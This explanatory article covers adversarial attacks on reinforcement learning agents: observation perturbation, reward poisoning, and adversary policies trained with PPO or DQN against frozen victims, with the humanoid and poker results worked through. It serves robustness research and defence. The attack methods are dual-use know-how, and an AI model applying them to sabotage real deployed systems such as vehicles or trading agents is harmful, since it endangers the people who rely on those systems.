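# Training adversarial policies with PPO and DQN to mislead a reinforcement learning agent

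## What does it mean to attack an agent through another agent's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Developers have applied it to board and video games, robotics, autonomous driving, negotiation and automated trading. In many of these settings, other agents or people act alongside the agent. A self-driving car drives among other cars, and some of the traders in a market may profit from a trading program's mistakes.

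An adversarial policy is a way of behaving that an attacker trains into one agent, the adversary, to make another agent, the victim, perform badly. The attacker influences the victim only through the adversary's actions in their shared environment, without altering the victim's sensors, rewards or code. The attacker can train the adversary with standard reinforcement learning algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or Deep Q-Networks (DQN).

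### Agents, rewards and policies

At every time step, an agent receives some information about its environment, chooses an action, and gets back a number called the reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, calls a complete description of the world a state and a partial description an observation. For example, a cyclist hidden from a car by a parked van is part of the state but missing from the car's observation.

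Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, trained an agent to play the video game Pong. Each observation was a stack of four consecutive screen images, since a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. The agent could move its paddle up, move it down or keep it still. Its reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 while play continued.

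An action that pays now may cost more later, so the agent's goal is the return, a sum of rewards over time in which later rewards usually count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. Behzadan and Munir set it to 0.99, which makes a point won a hundred steps from now worth about 0.37 of a point won immediately. If γ were 0, the agent would maximize only the next reward.

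A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent observes. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The value of a state under a given policy is the return an agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows the policy. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

The usual formal model for all this is the Markov decision process (MDP). Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and the discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action settle the odds of what comes next, whatever happened earlier. In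 an MDP the action values of the best possible policy satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} V^*(s')\, P(s' \mid s,a),$$

where the value of the next state is that of the best action available there:

$$V^*(s') = \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

The optimal value of an action, Q*, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. An agent that knew Q* would need no further planning, because it could take the action with the highest value in its current state.

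A table can hold those values in a small grid world, but not in Pong, where four images of 80 by 80 pixels contain 25,600 numbers and the agent will hardly ever see the same combination twice. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes the observation as input and outputs either an estimated Q value for each action, as in DQN, or a probability for each action, as in PPO. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs lead to high returns.

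This makes deep reinforcement learning practical, but it also creates a weakness that an attacker can exploit. A network produces an output even for inputs unlike any in its training, and nothing guarantees that this output is a sensible action.

### Two agents in one environment

An MDP models only one agent that adapts. Any other agents are part of the environment and have fixed behaviour, as Littman pointed out in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1994). A Markov game extends the model to two or more adaptive agents. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) uses a two-player version for its attack, in which each player has its own set of actions and its own reward function. The probability of the next state depends on the current state and both players' actions, and each player's reward may depend on them too. A game is zero-sum if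 one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in a penalty shoot-out. Driving is not zero-sum, because both drivers lose in a crash.

An MDP always has a best policy, but in a Markov game, how well a policy does depends on the opponent. The safest choice may be to randomise, because a player who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose to an opponent who notices. Littman demonstrated this with a simple game in which the optimal policy is probabilistic.

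An agent learning such a game needs opponents to practise against, and the common solution is self-play, in which the agent trains against current or past copies of itself or its opponent. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite the success of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi without learning from human games. Self-play is meant to bring the agent close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own policy. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, notes that an adversary could not exploit a victim that played such an equilibrium, but that self-play does not always converge to one. Even after millions of games, an agent may have met only the sort of opponent that self-play happens to produce.

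An adversary needs a policy that does well against one particular victim, even if every other player beats it, whereas ordinary training aims for a policy that wins against a range of players.

### Three routes of attack

Most research on attacking reinforcement learning agents has assumed that the attacker can alter what the victim observes, rather than act through another agent. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) made tiny changes to the images that fully trained agents received in four Atari games. For each pixel, their method calculates whether brightening or darkening it would do more to weaken the network's preferred action, then shifts the pixel slightly in that direction. Shifts of a thousandth of the brightness range cut the score by half or more in many cases. Changes that small disappear when the image is converted back to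 ordinary 8-bit colour, so no human viewer could see them. The attack often worked even when the researchers calculated the changes on a different network trained for the same game. The game itself ran as normal. In Pong, for example, the attack made the agent move its paddle to the wrong place without changing the ball's position.

An attacker can also train a network to choose these changes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang and Chen, 2021) showed that for a fixed agent there is an optimal way to distort its observations, and that an attacker can search for it with reinforcement learning. Researchers still use such learned attackers as baselines. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares its new attack with one from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), and Venkatesh and colleagues test their defences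 by freezing the defender and training a DQN to perturb its observations. All of this work assumes that the attacker can alter observations between the sensor and the policy. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this setting "widely adopted" and describes an adversary that intercepts sensor data before the policy acts on it.

A second option is to corrupt what the victim learns from, which researchers call poisoning. The attacker might change the rewards, replace the agent's actions before they take effect, alter how the environment responds, or tamper with a stored batch of training data; *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists studies of each. Altered rewards can lead an agent that learns Q values to adopt a policy the attacker has chosen, according to the review of earlier work in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State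 Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The damage remains in the agent's weights after the attack ends, but the attacker needs access to the victim's rewards or data while it is learning.

The remaining route is to act in the same world as the victim. Gleave and colleagues use two examples to argue that this route matters. Other drivers and pedestrians can affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but only through what they do in the street. They cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. In a financial market, an attacker can send orders to the exchange that appear in the victim's data feed, but cannot change how anybody else's orders appear there. In both cases the attacker has no direct access to the victim's inputs and no part in its training, so it can influence the victim only through its own actions, such as driving or trading.

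For an adversary in that position, behaviour may be the only means of attack. It also bypasses protections such as encryption and tamper-proof sensors, which guard against false data. The data here are true, because the other car really did swerve and the order really did arrive. However, the adversary has a much narrower choice of inputs, since it can only show the victim things it can physically bring about.

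The boundary between altering observations and acting in the world is less sharp than these examples suggest. Huang and colleagues speculated about paint on a road surface that would confuse a car's lane-following, and Behzadan and Munir about rearranging objects or pointing lasers at them. Neither method requires breaking into the victim's system. But an adversary, unlike a patch of paint, can respond to the victim at every step, which makes its behaviour a policy. The three routes also don't cover every kind of attack. Wu and colleagues count five targets (the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies), and Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks by whether they target the state, the action, the reward or the model. Overwriting a victim's actions or weights would work, but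 it takes at least as much access as tampering with its sensors.

### From policy induction to adversarial policies

Early papers covered all three routes within about three years. In January 2017, Behzadan and Munir described a "policy induction attack" on a DQN agent that was still learning Pong. They first trained their own DQN with the sign of the score reversed, to get a policy that lost as many games as possible. They also set up a replica of the victim's network, because they assumed the attacker could not see the victim's weights. Then, at each step of the victim's training, they looked up what the losing policy would do in the next state, calculated a change to the pixels that made the replica rate that action highest, and passed the altered images to the victim. The victim's rewards soon fell below those of an undisturbed agent, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

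The experiment covered only one game, and the victim was not a strong player. After about 16 hours of normal training, it won only 51% of its undisturbed matches against a modest computer opponent. The design already included an adversary trained by DQN, which the paper called an "adversarial policy", but that policy never played against the victim and only supplied bad moves for the victim to copy.

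Huang and colleagues followed a month later with their attack on agents that had finished training. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (June 2018), Behzadan and Munir trained an attacking car to hit another car in a racing simulator, with a reward of 200 for a collision minus the distance between the two cars. Over 100 runs, the attacking car needed an average of 22 simulated seconds to hit a car with a conventional planning controller, and 51 seconds to hit one that had learned to drive by deep reinforcement learning. They also wrote reward functions for subtler aims, such as making the target crash into something else or exploiting its avoidance manoeuvres to push it off its route, but their case study tested only direct collisions.

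A collision like that is weak evidence of a flaw in the victim, because even a perfect driver cannot always escape somebody determined to ram them. Gleave and colleagues make a similar point about the driving study, noting that even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative activity such as driving. They therefore chose two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium policy guarantees a certain result against any opponent, so a victim that does worse than this must have a weakness. Their adversaries mostly flailed on the ground, yet beat simulated humanoid robots that had trained by self-play. They also gave "adversarial policy" the meaning it has here, though other authors still use the phrase differently. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it refers to trained networks that add perturbations to a victim's observations.

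Anyone who wants to mount or guard against this type of attack needs to know which algorithm can train the adversary to find damaging behaviour when the attacker has little information beyond the victim's reactions, and how much practice against the victim that takes. They also need to know which policies the adversary can use within the limits of its situation. A robot in a sumo match loses if it falls over, a trader pays for every order, and a car that drives too strangely will attract attention long before it causes a crash.

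## Why does attacking a fixed victim become an ordinary reinforcement learning problem?

In a Markov game, each agent's best policy depends on the other's. But once the victim has stopped learning, its policy is fixed, so the adversary can treat the victim's reactions as part of the environment, like gravity or friction. The game then becomes an MDP with a single decision-maker, and any algorithm that can solve an MDP can in principle train the adversary.

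Gleave and colleagues argue that a fixed victim is a realistic assumption. Developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, since further training could introduce new faults. Any fault the developers missed also stays in place while an attacker looks for it.

### The victim as part of the environment

The adversary α and the victim ν play a Markov game. When the adversary takes action a_α and the victim takes action a_ν in state s, the game moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a_α, a_ν), and the adversary receives reward r(s, a_α, a_ν). The victim's policy, π_ν(a_ν | s), gives the probability that it takes action a_ν in state s.

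The adversary does not choose a_ν, but with π_ν fixed, the victim's action is just another source of chance. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, average over it with two sums:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

$$R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, r(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

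The victim's action no longer appears on the left-hand side of either equation. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the adversary's action, as the Markov property requires. The new probabilities still add up to 1, because they are weighted averages of probabilities that do. T_α and R_α therefore form an MDP together with the original states, the adversary's actions and the discount factor. The equation for the optimal action values, Q*, applies to this MDP with T_α in place of P and R_α in place of R.

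Every MDP of this kind has a deterministic optimal policy, so the adversary does not need to randomise. This holds even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a frozen opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

### A two-step example

Suppose a humanoid robot, the victim, has to take two steps past an adversary. At each step, the adversary either stands and blocks or lies down, and the victim takes either a long stride or a short one. A long stride gets the victim safely past a standing adversary but often makes it trip over one lying down. A short stride is safe when the adversary is lying down but leaves the victim within reach of a push from a standing one. The adversary wins if the victim falls at least once. This victim takes each stride half the time.

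| Adversary's action | Chance of a fall, long stride | Chance of a fall, short stride | Average for this victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks upright | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lies down | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

The two stride columns contain the rules of the game, T. The last column contains T_α, which combines the rules with the victim's habits.

The adversary can now plan backwards from the end. With one step left, lying down wins with probability 0.4 and blocking with probability 0.1, so the value of that state is 0.4. At the first step, lying down is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, while blocking is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. The best policy is to lie down both times, which wins 64% of games. Always blocking wins 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

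An attacker who knew the rules but not the victim's policy could not have filled in the last column. Lying down is the better choice only if the victim takes long strides more than a fifth of the time. Against a victim that took them a tenth of the time, blocking would cause a fall with probability 0.18 per step and lying down with probability 0.08. Gleave and colleagues note that, in general, an attacker with black-box access does not know T_α even if it knows T, so it has to learn.

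The attacker learns by playing against the victim. Each step produces one sample from T_α, because the victim supplies the missing action. In the example, a hundred tries of each posture would produce about 10 falls from blocking and 40 from lying down, enough to tell the two apart. A simulated humanoid can take far too many positions to count outcomes for each one, so attackers train a neural network on the samples instead.

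What the adversary learns this way depends on the victim it trains against. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, point out that a learner that cannot see its opponent's actions cannot separate the rules of the environment from the opponent's policy, so it learns a model of how the environment behaves with that one opponent. This is not a problem for an attacker with a single target, but the adversary is not guaranteed to work against another victim, or against the same victim after an update.

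### Attacks on observations, actions and rewards

A similar reduction works for attackers who tamper with the victim's data. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved that the best attack on a fixed victim is the solution to an MDP. This holds whether the attacker alters the environment's state, the victim's observations, actions or rewards, or any combination of these.

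Their construction splits each time step into four moments: the environment enters a state, the victim receives an observation, the victim's action reaches the environment, and the reward reaches the victim. At each moment the attacker may make a substitution from a permitted set, such as replacing an image with one that looks much like it. The state of the attacker's MDP records what has happened so far within the time step. Since one step of the original problem now takes four, the discount factor becomes γ^(1/4), which keeps the discounting per original step the same.

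The attacker also chooses its goal. If its reward is the negative of the victim's, it will learn to lower the victim's reward as much as possible. If it earns 1 whenever the victim takes an action the attacker has picked for that state, it will learn to steer the victim toward those actions.

McMahan and colleagues showed this on a ten-by-ten grid that the victim had to cross within 20 moves without stepping in lava. The victim scored 3 when it was not attacked. The attacker could intervene only in two regions at the edges, but the best attack on the victim's perception lowered its score to −100, and the best attack on its actions lowered it to −160.

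When the number of states is finite, an attacker who knows both the environment and the victim can compute the best attack in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Defence is harder, because the defender must find a policy that performs well even against the best attack on that policy. McMahan and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-hard in general if the attacker can alter observations, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. It is tractable in fully observable environments where the attacker cannot alter the victim's observations.

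### Victims with memory and victims of unknown type

T_α relies on the victim choosing its action from the current state alone, but many victims don't. In three of the four games that Gleave and colleagues used, the victims had LSTM networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. Two moments in a sumo match may look identical to the adversary, yet the victim may react differently because of what happened earlier.

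The solution is to include the victim's memory in the state. Zhu and Lin prove that if the victim's choice depends on the last K steps, the adversary faces an MDP whose states combine the current situation with those K steps. The adversary then needs no more memory than the victim has. For example, K is 1 for tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's previous move. McMahan and colleagues extend their construction to victims with finite memory in the same way.

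Including remembered steps in the state makes the problem much larger. In a game with 10 states and 4 combinations of the players' actions, each remembered step has 40 possibilities, so three steps of memory multiply the number of states by 64,000.

A victim with an LSTM adds a further difficulty because black-box access does not reveal the internal activations that make up its memory. The adversary then faces a partially observable problem, in which it sees part of the state and has to infer the rest from what has happened so far. It can use a memory of its own to do this, or it can ignore the hidden part and learn a policy that works well on average. Hidden memory does not guarantee safety, since Gleave and colleagues' adversaries beat some of the LSTM victims.

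A similar problem arises when the attacker does not know which victim it will meet. Suppose half the robots in the two-step game always take long strides and the other half always take short ones. Long strides are as common overall as before, but lying down twice now wins only 48% of games, because it topples 96% of the robots that take long strides and none of the others. An adversary wins 58% of games if it lies down first, watches the victim's stride, and then blocks upright if the stride was short.

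That adversary has to remember the first step, even though facing each type of robot alone would be an ordinary MDP. Zhu and Lin prove that finding the best policy against a mixture of types means solving a partially observable problem, which is computationally hard. In general, no fixed length of memory is enough.

If the victim is still learning, the problem changes again, because the adversary's actions alter the policy it is attacking. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) includes learning algorithms such as Q-learning among the policies that leave the other agent with a partially observable problem, but the hidden state then includes what the victim has learned so far.

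### Best response and exploitability

A policy that solves the adversary's MDP is a best response, meaning that it does as well as any policy can against one given opponent policy. If u(π_α, π_ν) is the adversary's expected return when the two policies meet, then

$$BR(\pi_\nu) = \arg\max_{\pi_\alpha} u(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu).$$

Exploitability is how much worse than its equilibrium value a policy does against its best response. In a zero-sum game, the victim's exploitability is

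$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} u(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v^*,$$

where v* is the adversary's expected return when both sides play an equilibrium.

In the two-step game, an equilibrium victim takes a long stride one time in five. It then falls with probability 0.16 per step whatever the adversary does, so it loses 1 − 0.84², or 29%, of its games. The victim that chooses its strides evenly loses 64% against the adversary's best response, so its exploitability is about 35 percentage points.

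The maximum in the formula is over every possible adversary, but a training run produces only one, so the trained adversary's return is a lower bound on what a best response would achieve. An adversary that does better than v* shows that the victim has a weakness, but if it does badly, the victim may be robust or the training may have failed. For example, an attacker whose training got stuck on blocking upright would win 19% of games and might conclude that the victim was safer than an equilibrium player.

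### How much trained adversaries miss

Researchers can measure this shortfall in games small or simple enough for them to calculate the exact best response. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) did so in *Approximate Exploitability* for an attacker that combines a neural network with search. Before each move, the attacker simulates many continuations, using the victim's policy to predict the victim's replies. In games with hidden cards, it also uses that policy to work out which cards the victim is likely to hold.

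This requires more than black-box access, although Timbers and colleagues note that an attacker who sees only the victim's moves could train an imitation of the victim and search with that. A poor imitation would weaken the attack, but the result would still be a valid lower bound.

The attacker earned at least 95% of the achievable reward in 11 of 13 games against victims that moved at random, and 90% in the other two. It earned about 95% or more in small card and pursuit games against victims that approximated an equilibrium.

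Timbers and colleagues then tested their attacker against some very crude poker players in three versions of the game. Against one that always called, the attacker recovered 97% to 99% of the exact best response's winnings. It did worst against one that always raised, recovering 89% in limit Texas hold'em and at least 77% in the no-limit game, where the researchers had only an upper limit on the best response's winnings. A player that ignores its cards and always does the same thing is about the easiest target possible, so the attacker may fall further short against harder victims.

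It is infeasible to compute exactly how much a strong victim can lose, and different attacks can give very different estimates. Timbers and colleagues' attacker beat Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit hold'em, by 1.26 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). An older attack built on hand-written poker rules had won between 0.5 and 0.8 big blinds per hand, but it won about 4 when its designers restricted it to checking or calling in the first two betting rounds. The comparison is rough because Timbers and colleagues played against a reconstruction of Slumbot and allowed different bet sizes. Even so, their figure probably underestimates how much Slumbot could lose.

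Their experiments in Go used two agents trained by AlphaZero's method, which combines self-play with search. The agents differed in how they learned to predict the winner. At first the attacker won about 20% of its games against one agent and 40% against the other. The researchers then trained the attacker on a curriculum, starting with a victim that simulated only one continuation per move and increasing the number to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the usual 800. The attacker's win rate rose to around 90% against the full-strength victims, which had not changed. The training took a lot of computing power, with each experiment using about 128 of Google's TPU chips just to generate games.

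The agent that lost 40% of its games in the initial attack was the better player, winning about 77% of the games between the two. A developer who chose between them by having them play each other would have picked the one that was easier to exploit.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, a game with a very small deck, Timbers and colleagues compared a victim that always folded with one produced by seven iterations of an equilibrium-seeking algorithm. Their exact exploitabilities were almost equal, at 1 and 1.01, but the second victim was harder for the attacker to exploit. That difference could determine whether an attacker with limited access to the victim succeeds.

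Later researchers have used simpler attackers for the same purpose. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a DQN attacker's winnings against a Liar's Poker program as a lower bound. Holeček and Lisý compare programs in games too large for exact calculation by freezing each program and training ten PPO attackers against it from each side. They test each attacker over 100,000 games and keep the best result for each side. They call the total a "budgeted lower bound" and warn against comparing it with figures from a different training budget.

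In a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, the researchers' own program had an average estimate of 0.17, compared with 0.36 for the standard version of the same learning algorithm. Matches between their program and the standard ones showed no difference in strength, so the attackers again revealed a difference that ordinary play had missed.

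## How does PPO train an adversarial policy?

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced PPO as a general method for training agents in simulated robotics and video games. An attacker can use it unchanged when the victim's policy is frozen, because the victim is then part of the environment and the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

PPO adjusts the adversary's policy network directly. It makes actions more probable in similar situations if they turned out better than expected, and less probable if they turned out worse. It also limits how much one batch of experience can change the policy, which is why it is called "proximal".

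### One round of training

The adversary starts with random weights, so its first movements are random. It plays a fixed number of steps against the victim and records every observation, action and reward. Gleave and colleagues ran eight copies of the game in parallel and collected 16,384 steps per batch, or 2,048 from each copy.

*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a re-implementation of the attack, does this with very little code. A wrapper around the two-player game accepts the adversary's action, runs the victim's network to get the victim's action, and passes both to the game. The wrapper returns only the adversary's observation and reward.

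PPO next works out which actions deserve credit. A second network, the value network V, estimates the value of each state for the adversary. After each step, PPO compares this estimate with what happened:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose V is 0.30 for the current state. The adversary rolls onto its side, gets no reward yet, and reaches a state where V is 0.50. With γ = 0.99, δ is 0.99 × 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.195, so the step went better than expected.

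An action may also pay off later, so PPO adds the δ values of later steps, with weights that shrink at each step:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The sum is the estimated advantage of the action. Gleave and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so each step counts about 94% as much as the one before it. An action's advantage includes less than 5% of the δ from 50 steps later. A win at the end of a game therefore gives direct credit mainly to the last few dozen actions. Earlier actions receive credit over many rounds, as the value network learns which positions tend to lead to wins.

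PPO then changes the policy's weights, θ. For each recorded action, it calculates the ratio between the action's probability under the new weights and its probability when the adversary took it:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The weights should make this ratio large for actions with a positive advantage and small for actions with a negative one. Without a limit, a few lucky games could change the policy drastically. PPO therefore maximizes a clipped objective, averaged over the batch:

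$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

With the common setting ε = 0.2, the clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8. Suppose an action had probability 0.10 and the new weights raise it to 0.15, a ratio of 1.5. If the action's advantage is +2, the ratio times the advantage is 3.0 without clipping and 2.4 with it, and PPO uses the smaller value. Raising the probability beyond 0.12 does not increase the objective, so this action no longer moves the weights toward a higher probability.

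The minimum makes clipping one-sided, as the four possible cases show:

| New probability (old: 0.10) | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | PPO counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.5 | +2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | +2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |

In the middle two rows, the policy has made a bad action more likely or a good action less likely. PPO uses the unclipped value in these cases, so the objective still pushes the policy to reverse the change.

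A simulated humanoid moves by applying a torque to each joint, and each torque can take any value in a range instead of coming from a list of actions. The network outputs the centre of a bell curve for each torque, so PPO compares probability densities instead of probabilities. The width of the curves determines how much the adversary varies its movements between attempts.

Gleave and colleagues split each batch into four parts and went through it four times, making 16 weight updates. PPO then discards the batch because the advantages measure how the old policy's actions turned out, and the ratio can correct only for small differences between the old and new policies. The updated policy then plays against the victim again, and this cycle repeats about 1,220 times in 20 million steps.

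Clipping makes a large difference to the result. In 2017, Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit on policy changes, the average was −0.39, mostly because the policy for one task ended far worse than it began.

### Humanoids that win by falling over

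In their 2019 experiments, Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that other researchers had trained and released. The agents controlled simulated robots in two-player games, and each one observed the positions of its opponent's joints as well as its own. These agents had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. Training each adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

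The adversary received a single reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Gleave and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, which determine a run's starting weights and chance events. They compared the adversaries with the opponents from the original self-play, an opponent that moved at random, and one that applied no force to its joints.

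In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The best of the five adversaries won 86% of 1,000 games as the blocker, compared with 47% for the blocker trained by self-play. The adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground and held contorted positions, and the runner fell over. Random and motionless blockers won less than 1% of games, so the adversary had to find particular positions that stopped this runner, rather than just lie on the ground.

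Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out, with the adversary as goalkeeper. Gleave and colleagues attacked three kickers, and against the median one, the adversary did better than any goalkeeper trained through self-play. The evidence is less striking than in You Shall Not Pass because these kickers often fail to score even without real opposition. Goalkeepers that moved randomly or stayed still won 30% to 50% of games.

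The re-implementation reports a win rate of 81% for its best adversary in this game. That adversary also moved seemingly at random on the ground, but the kicker did not fall. It simply failed to kick the ball before time ran out. The results depended heavily on which kicker the adversary faced:

| Kicker | Wins against adversaries | Wins against self-play goalkeepers | Wins against a random goalkeeper |
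|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–38% | 58% | 62% |
| 2 | 32–33% | 33–35% | 45% |
| 3 | 17–18% | 38–39% | 68% |

The attack was far more effective than ordinary goalkeeping against the third kicker, but barely more effective against the second. The ranges are narrow because all three adversaries, each trained against a different kicker, had nearly the same effect on any given kicker.

Plain PPO has also done worse in You Shall Not Pass when later researchers trained it as a baseline. The re-implementation reached 71%. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, measured about 60%, and Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, measured 51%, hardly more than the blocker from self-play. Part of the gap is probably because 86% was the best of five runs. Reporting the best run is fair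 if the question is what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker can also train several adversaries and keep the best, as Zheng and colleagues point out. But a single run may fall well short of 86%.

### The trouble with rewarding only wins

A reward that arrives only at the end of a game is called sparse. With a sparse reward, the attacker doesn't need to know what the victim's weakness looks like. Gleave and colleagues' adversary, for example, learned to lie down without being rewarded specifically for doing so. But until the adversary wins a game, the reward doesn't distinguish promising movements from useless ones.

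If the adversarial policy loses every game in a batch, the value network learns to predict a loss from every position, and each game then ends as predicted. The δ values and the advantages shrink toward zero, so the updates carry no information about how to win.

Early in training in You Shall Not Pass, the adversary has few wins to learn from. A game lasts at most 500 steps, so a batch of 16,384 steps holds about 33 full-length games, or more if some end early. Since a random blocker wins less than 1% of the time, many early batches may contain one win or none. Discounting further weakens the signal from a distant win. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its original value. Early training was easier for the victims because their designers gave them additional rewards at each step.

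Results therefore depend heavily on luck. The adversary may find a useful position early in one run and improve from there, but end up with a mediocre policy in another. Gleave and colleagues also left out the entropy bonus, an optional term in PPO's objective that rewards randomness in the policy, so exploration depended on the random variation in the torques.

Some winning moves are almost impossible to find this way. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) describes one in a simple fighting game, a special attack that wins the round if it lands. To use it, the player has to choose any of three attack actions, of the six available actions, for 15 steps in a row, and then release the button while pressing a direction. A random player does this with probability (1/2)¹⁵ × 1/3, or about 0.001%. Agents trained by four different methods hardly ever used the move. One version of PPO learned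 it briefly and then lost it.

More randomness would not necessarily help, because an agent that keeps varying its actions is less likely to hold a button for 15 steps. McDonald and colleagues suggest that entropy bonuses may make such moves harder to learn. When they added special actions that start and release the charge, the agent used the move much more often.

### Rewarding the adversary for exploring

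Zheng and colleagues tried to make the search less dependent on luck. Their method, Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy (IMAP), pays the adversary a bonus for exploring, in addition to the reward for winning. Researchers call such a bonus intrinsic because the training program generates it, while the reward for winning comes from the game. The adversary maximizes

$$J = J_{\text{win}} + \tau J_{\text{explore}},$$

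where τ sets the strength of the bonus. PPO estimates one advantage for winning and another for exploring, adds them with the same weight τ, and puts the sum into the clipped objective.

The researchers designed four bonuses. One rewards the adversary for covering many states evenly, and another for reaching states unlike any it has seen since training began. A third rewards it for luring the victim toward a chosen bad state, and a fourth for acting differently from its own earlier policies.

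The bonus for new states did best on average. To calculate it, IMAP keeps the states from all previous batches and measures how far each new state lies from its near neighbours among them. The bonus is larger when this distance is large, because the adversary has rarely visited similar states. IMAP uses the stored states only to measure novelty, and PPO still discards old batches when it updates the policy.

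In a two-player game, either the adversary or the victim can be in a new state, and IMAP gives each kind of novelty a weight. In You Shall Not Pass, it worked well when the weights were equal and when only the victim's states counted. When only the adversary's states counted, the win rate fell to about 60%, the same as plain PPO. New postures apparently helped little unless they also put the victim in unfamiliar situations.

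An adversary can become so absorbed in exploring that it neglects to win. IMAP therefore adjusts the bonus automatically, with

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1+\beta}, \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \beta - \eta \times (\text{change in win rate}).$$

Training starts with β = 0 and the bonus at full strength. If η is 10 and the win rate drops by 10 percentage points after an update, β rises to 1 and the bonus halves. If the win rate recovers, the bonus grows again.

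In You Shall Not Pass, Zheng and colleagues' adversary with an exploration bonus won 83.91% of games, compared with 59.64% for their plain PPO adversary. In Kick and Defend, the bonus raised the win rate from 47.02% to 56.96%. Gleave and colleagues' best plain PPO run still did slightly better in You Shall Not Pass, winning 86% of games. Exploration therefore improved training in Zheng and colleagues' set-up, but these results don't show that the bonus finds attacks that plain PPO couldn't find in several attempts.

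Better exploration also changed the adversary's behaviour. The adversary learned to move into the runner's path and intercept it, which is closer to normal blocking, while the plain PPO adversary collapsed on the ground and failed to stop the runner.

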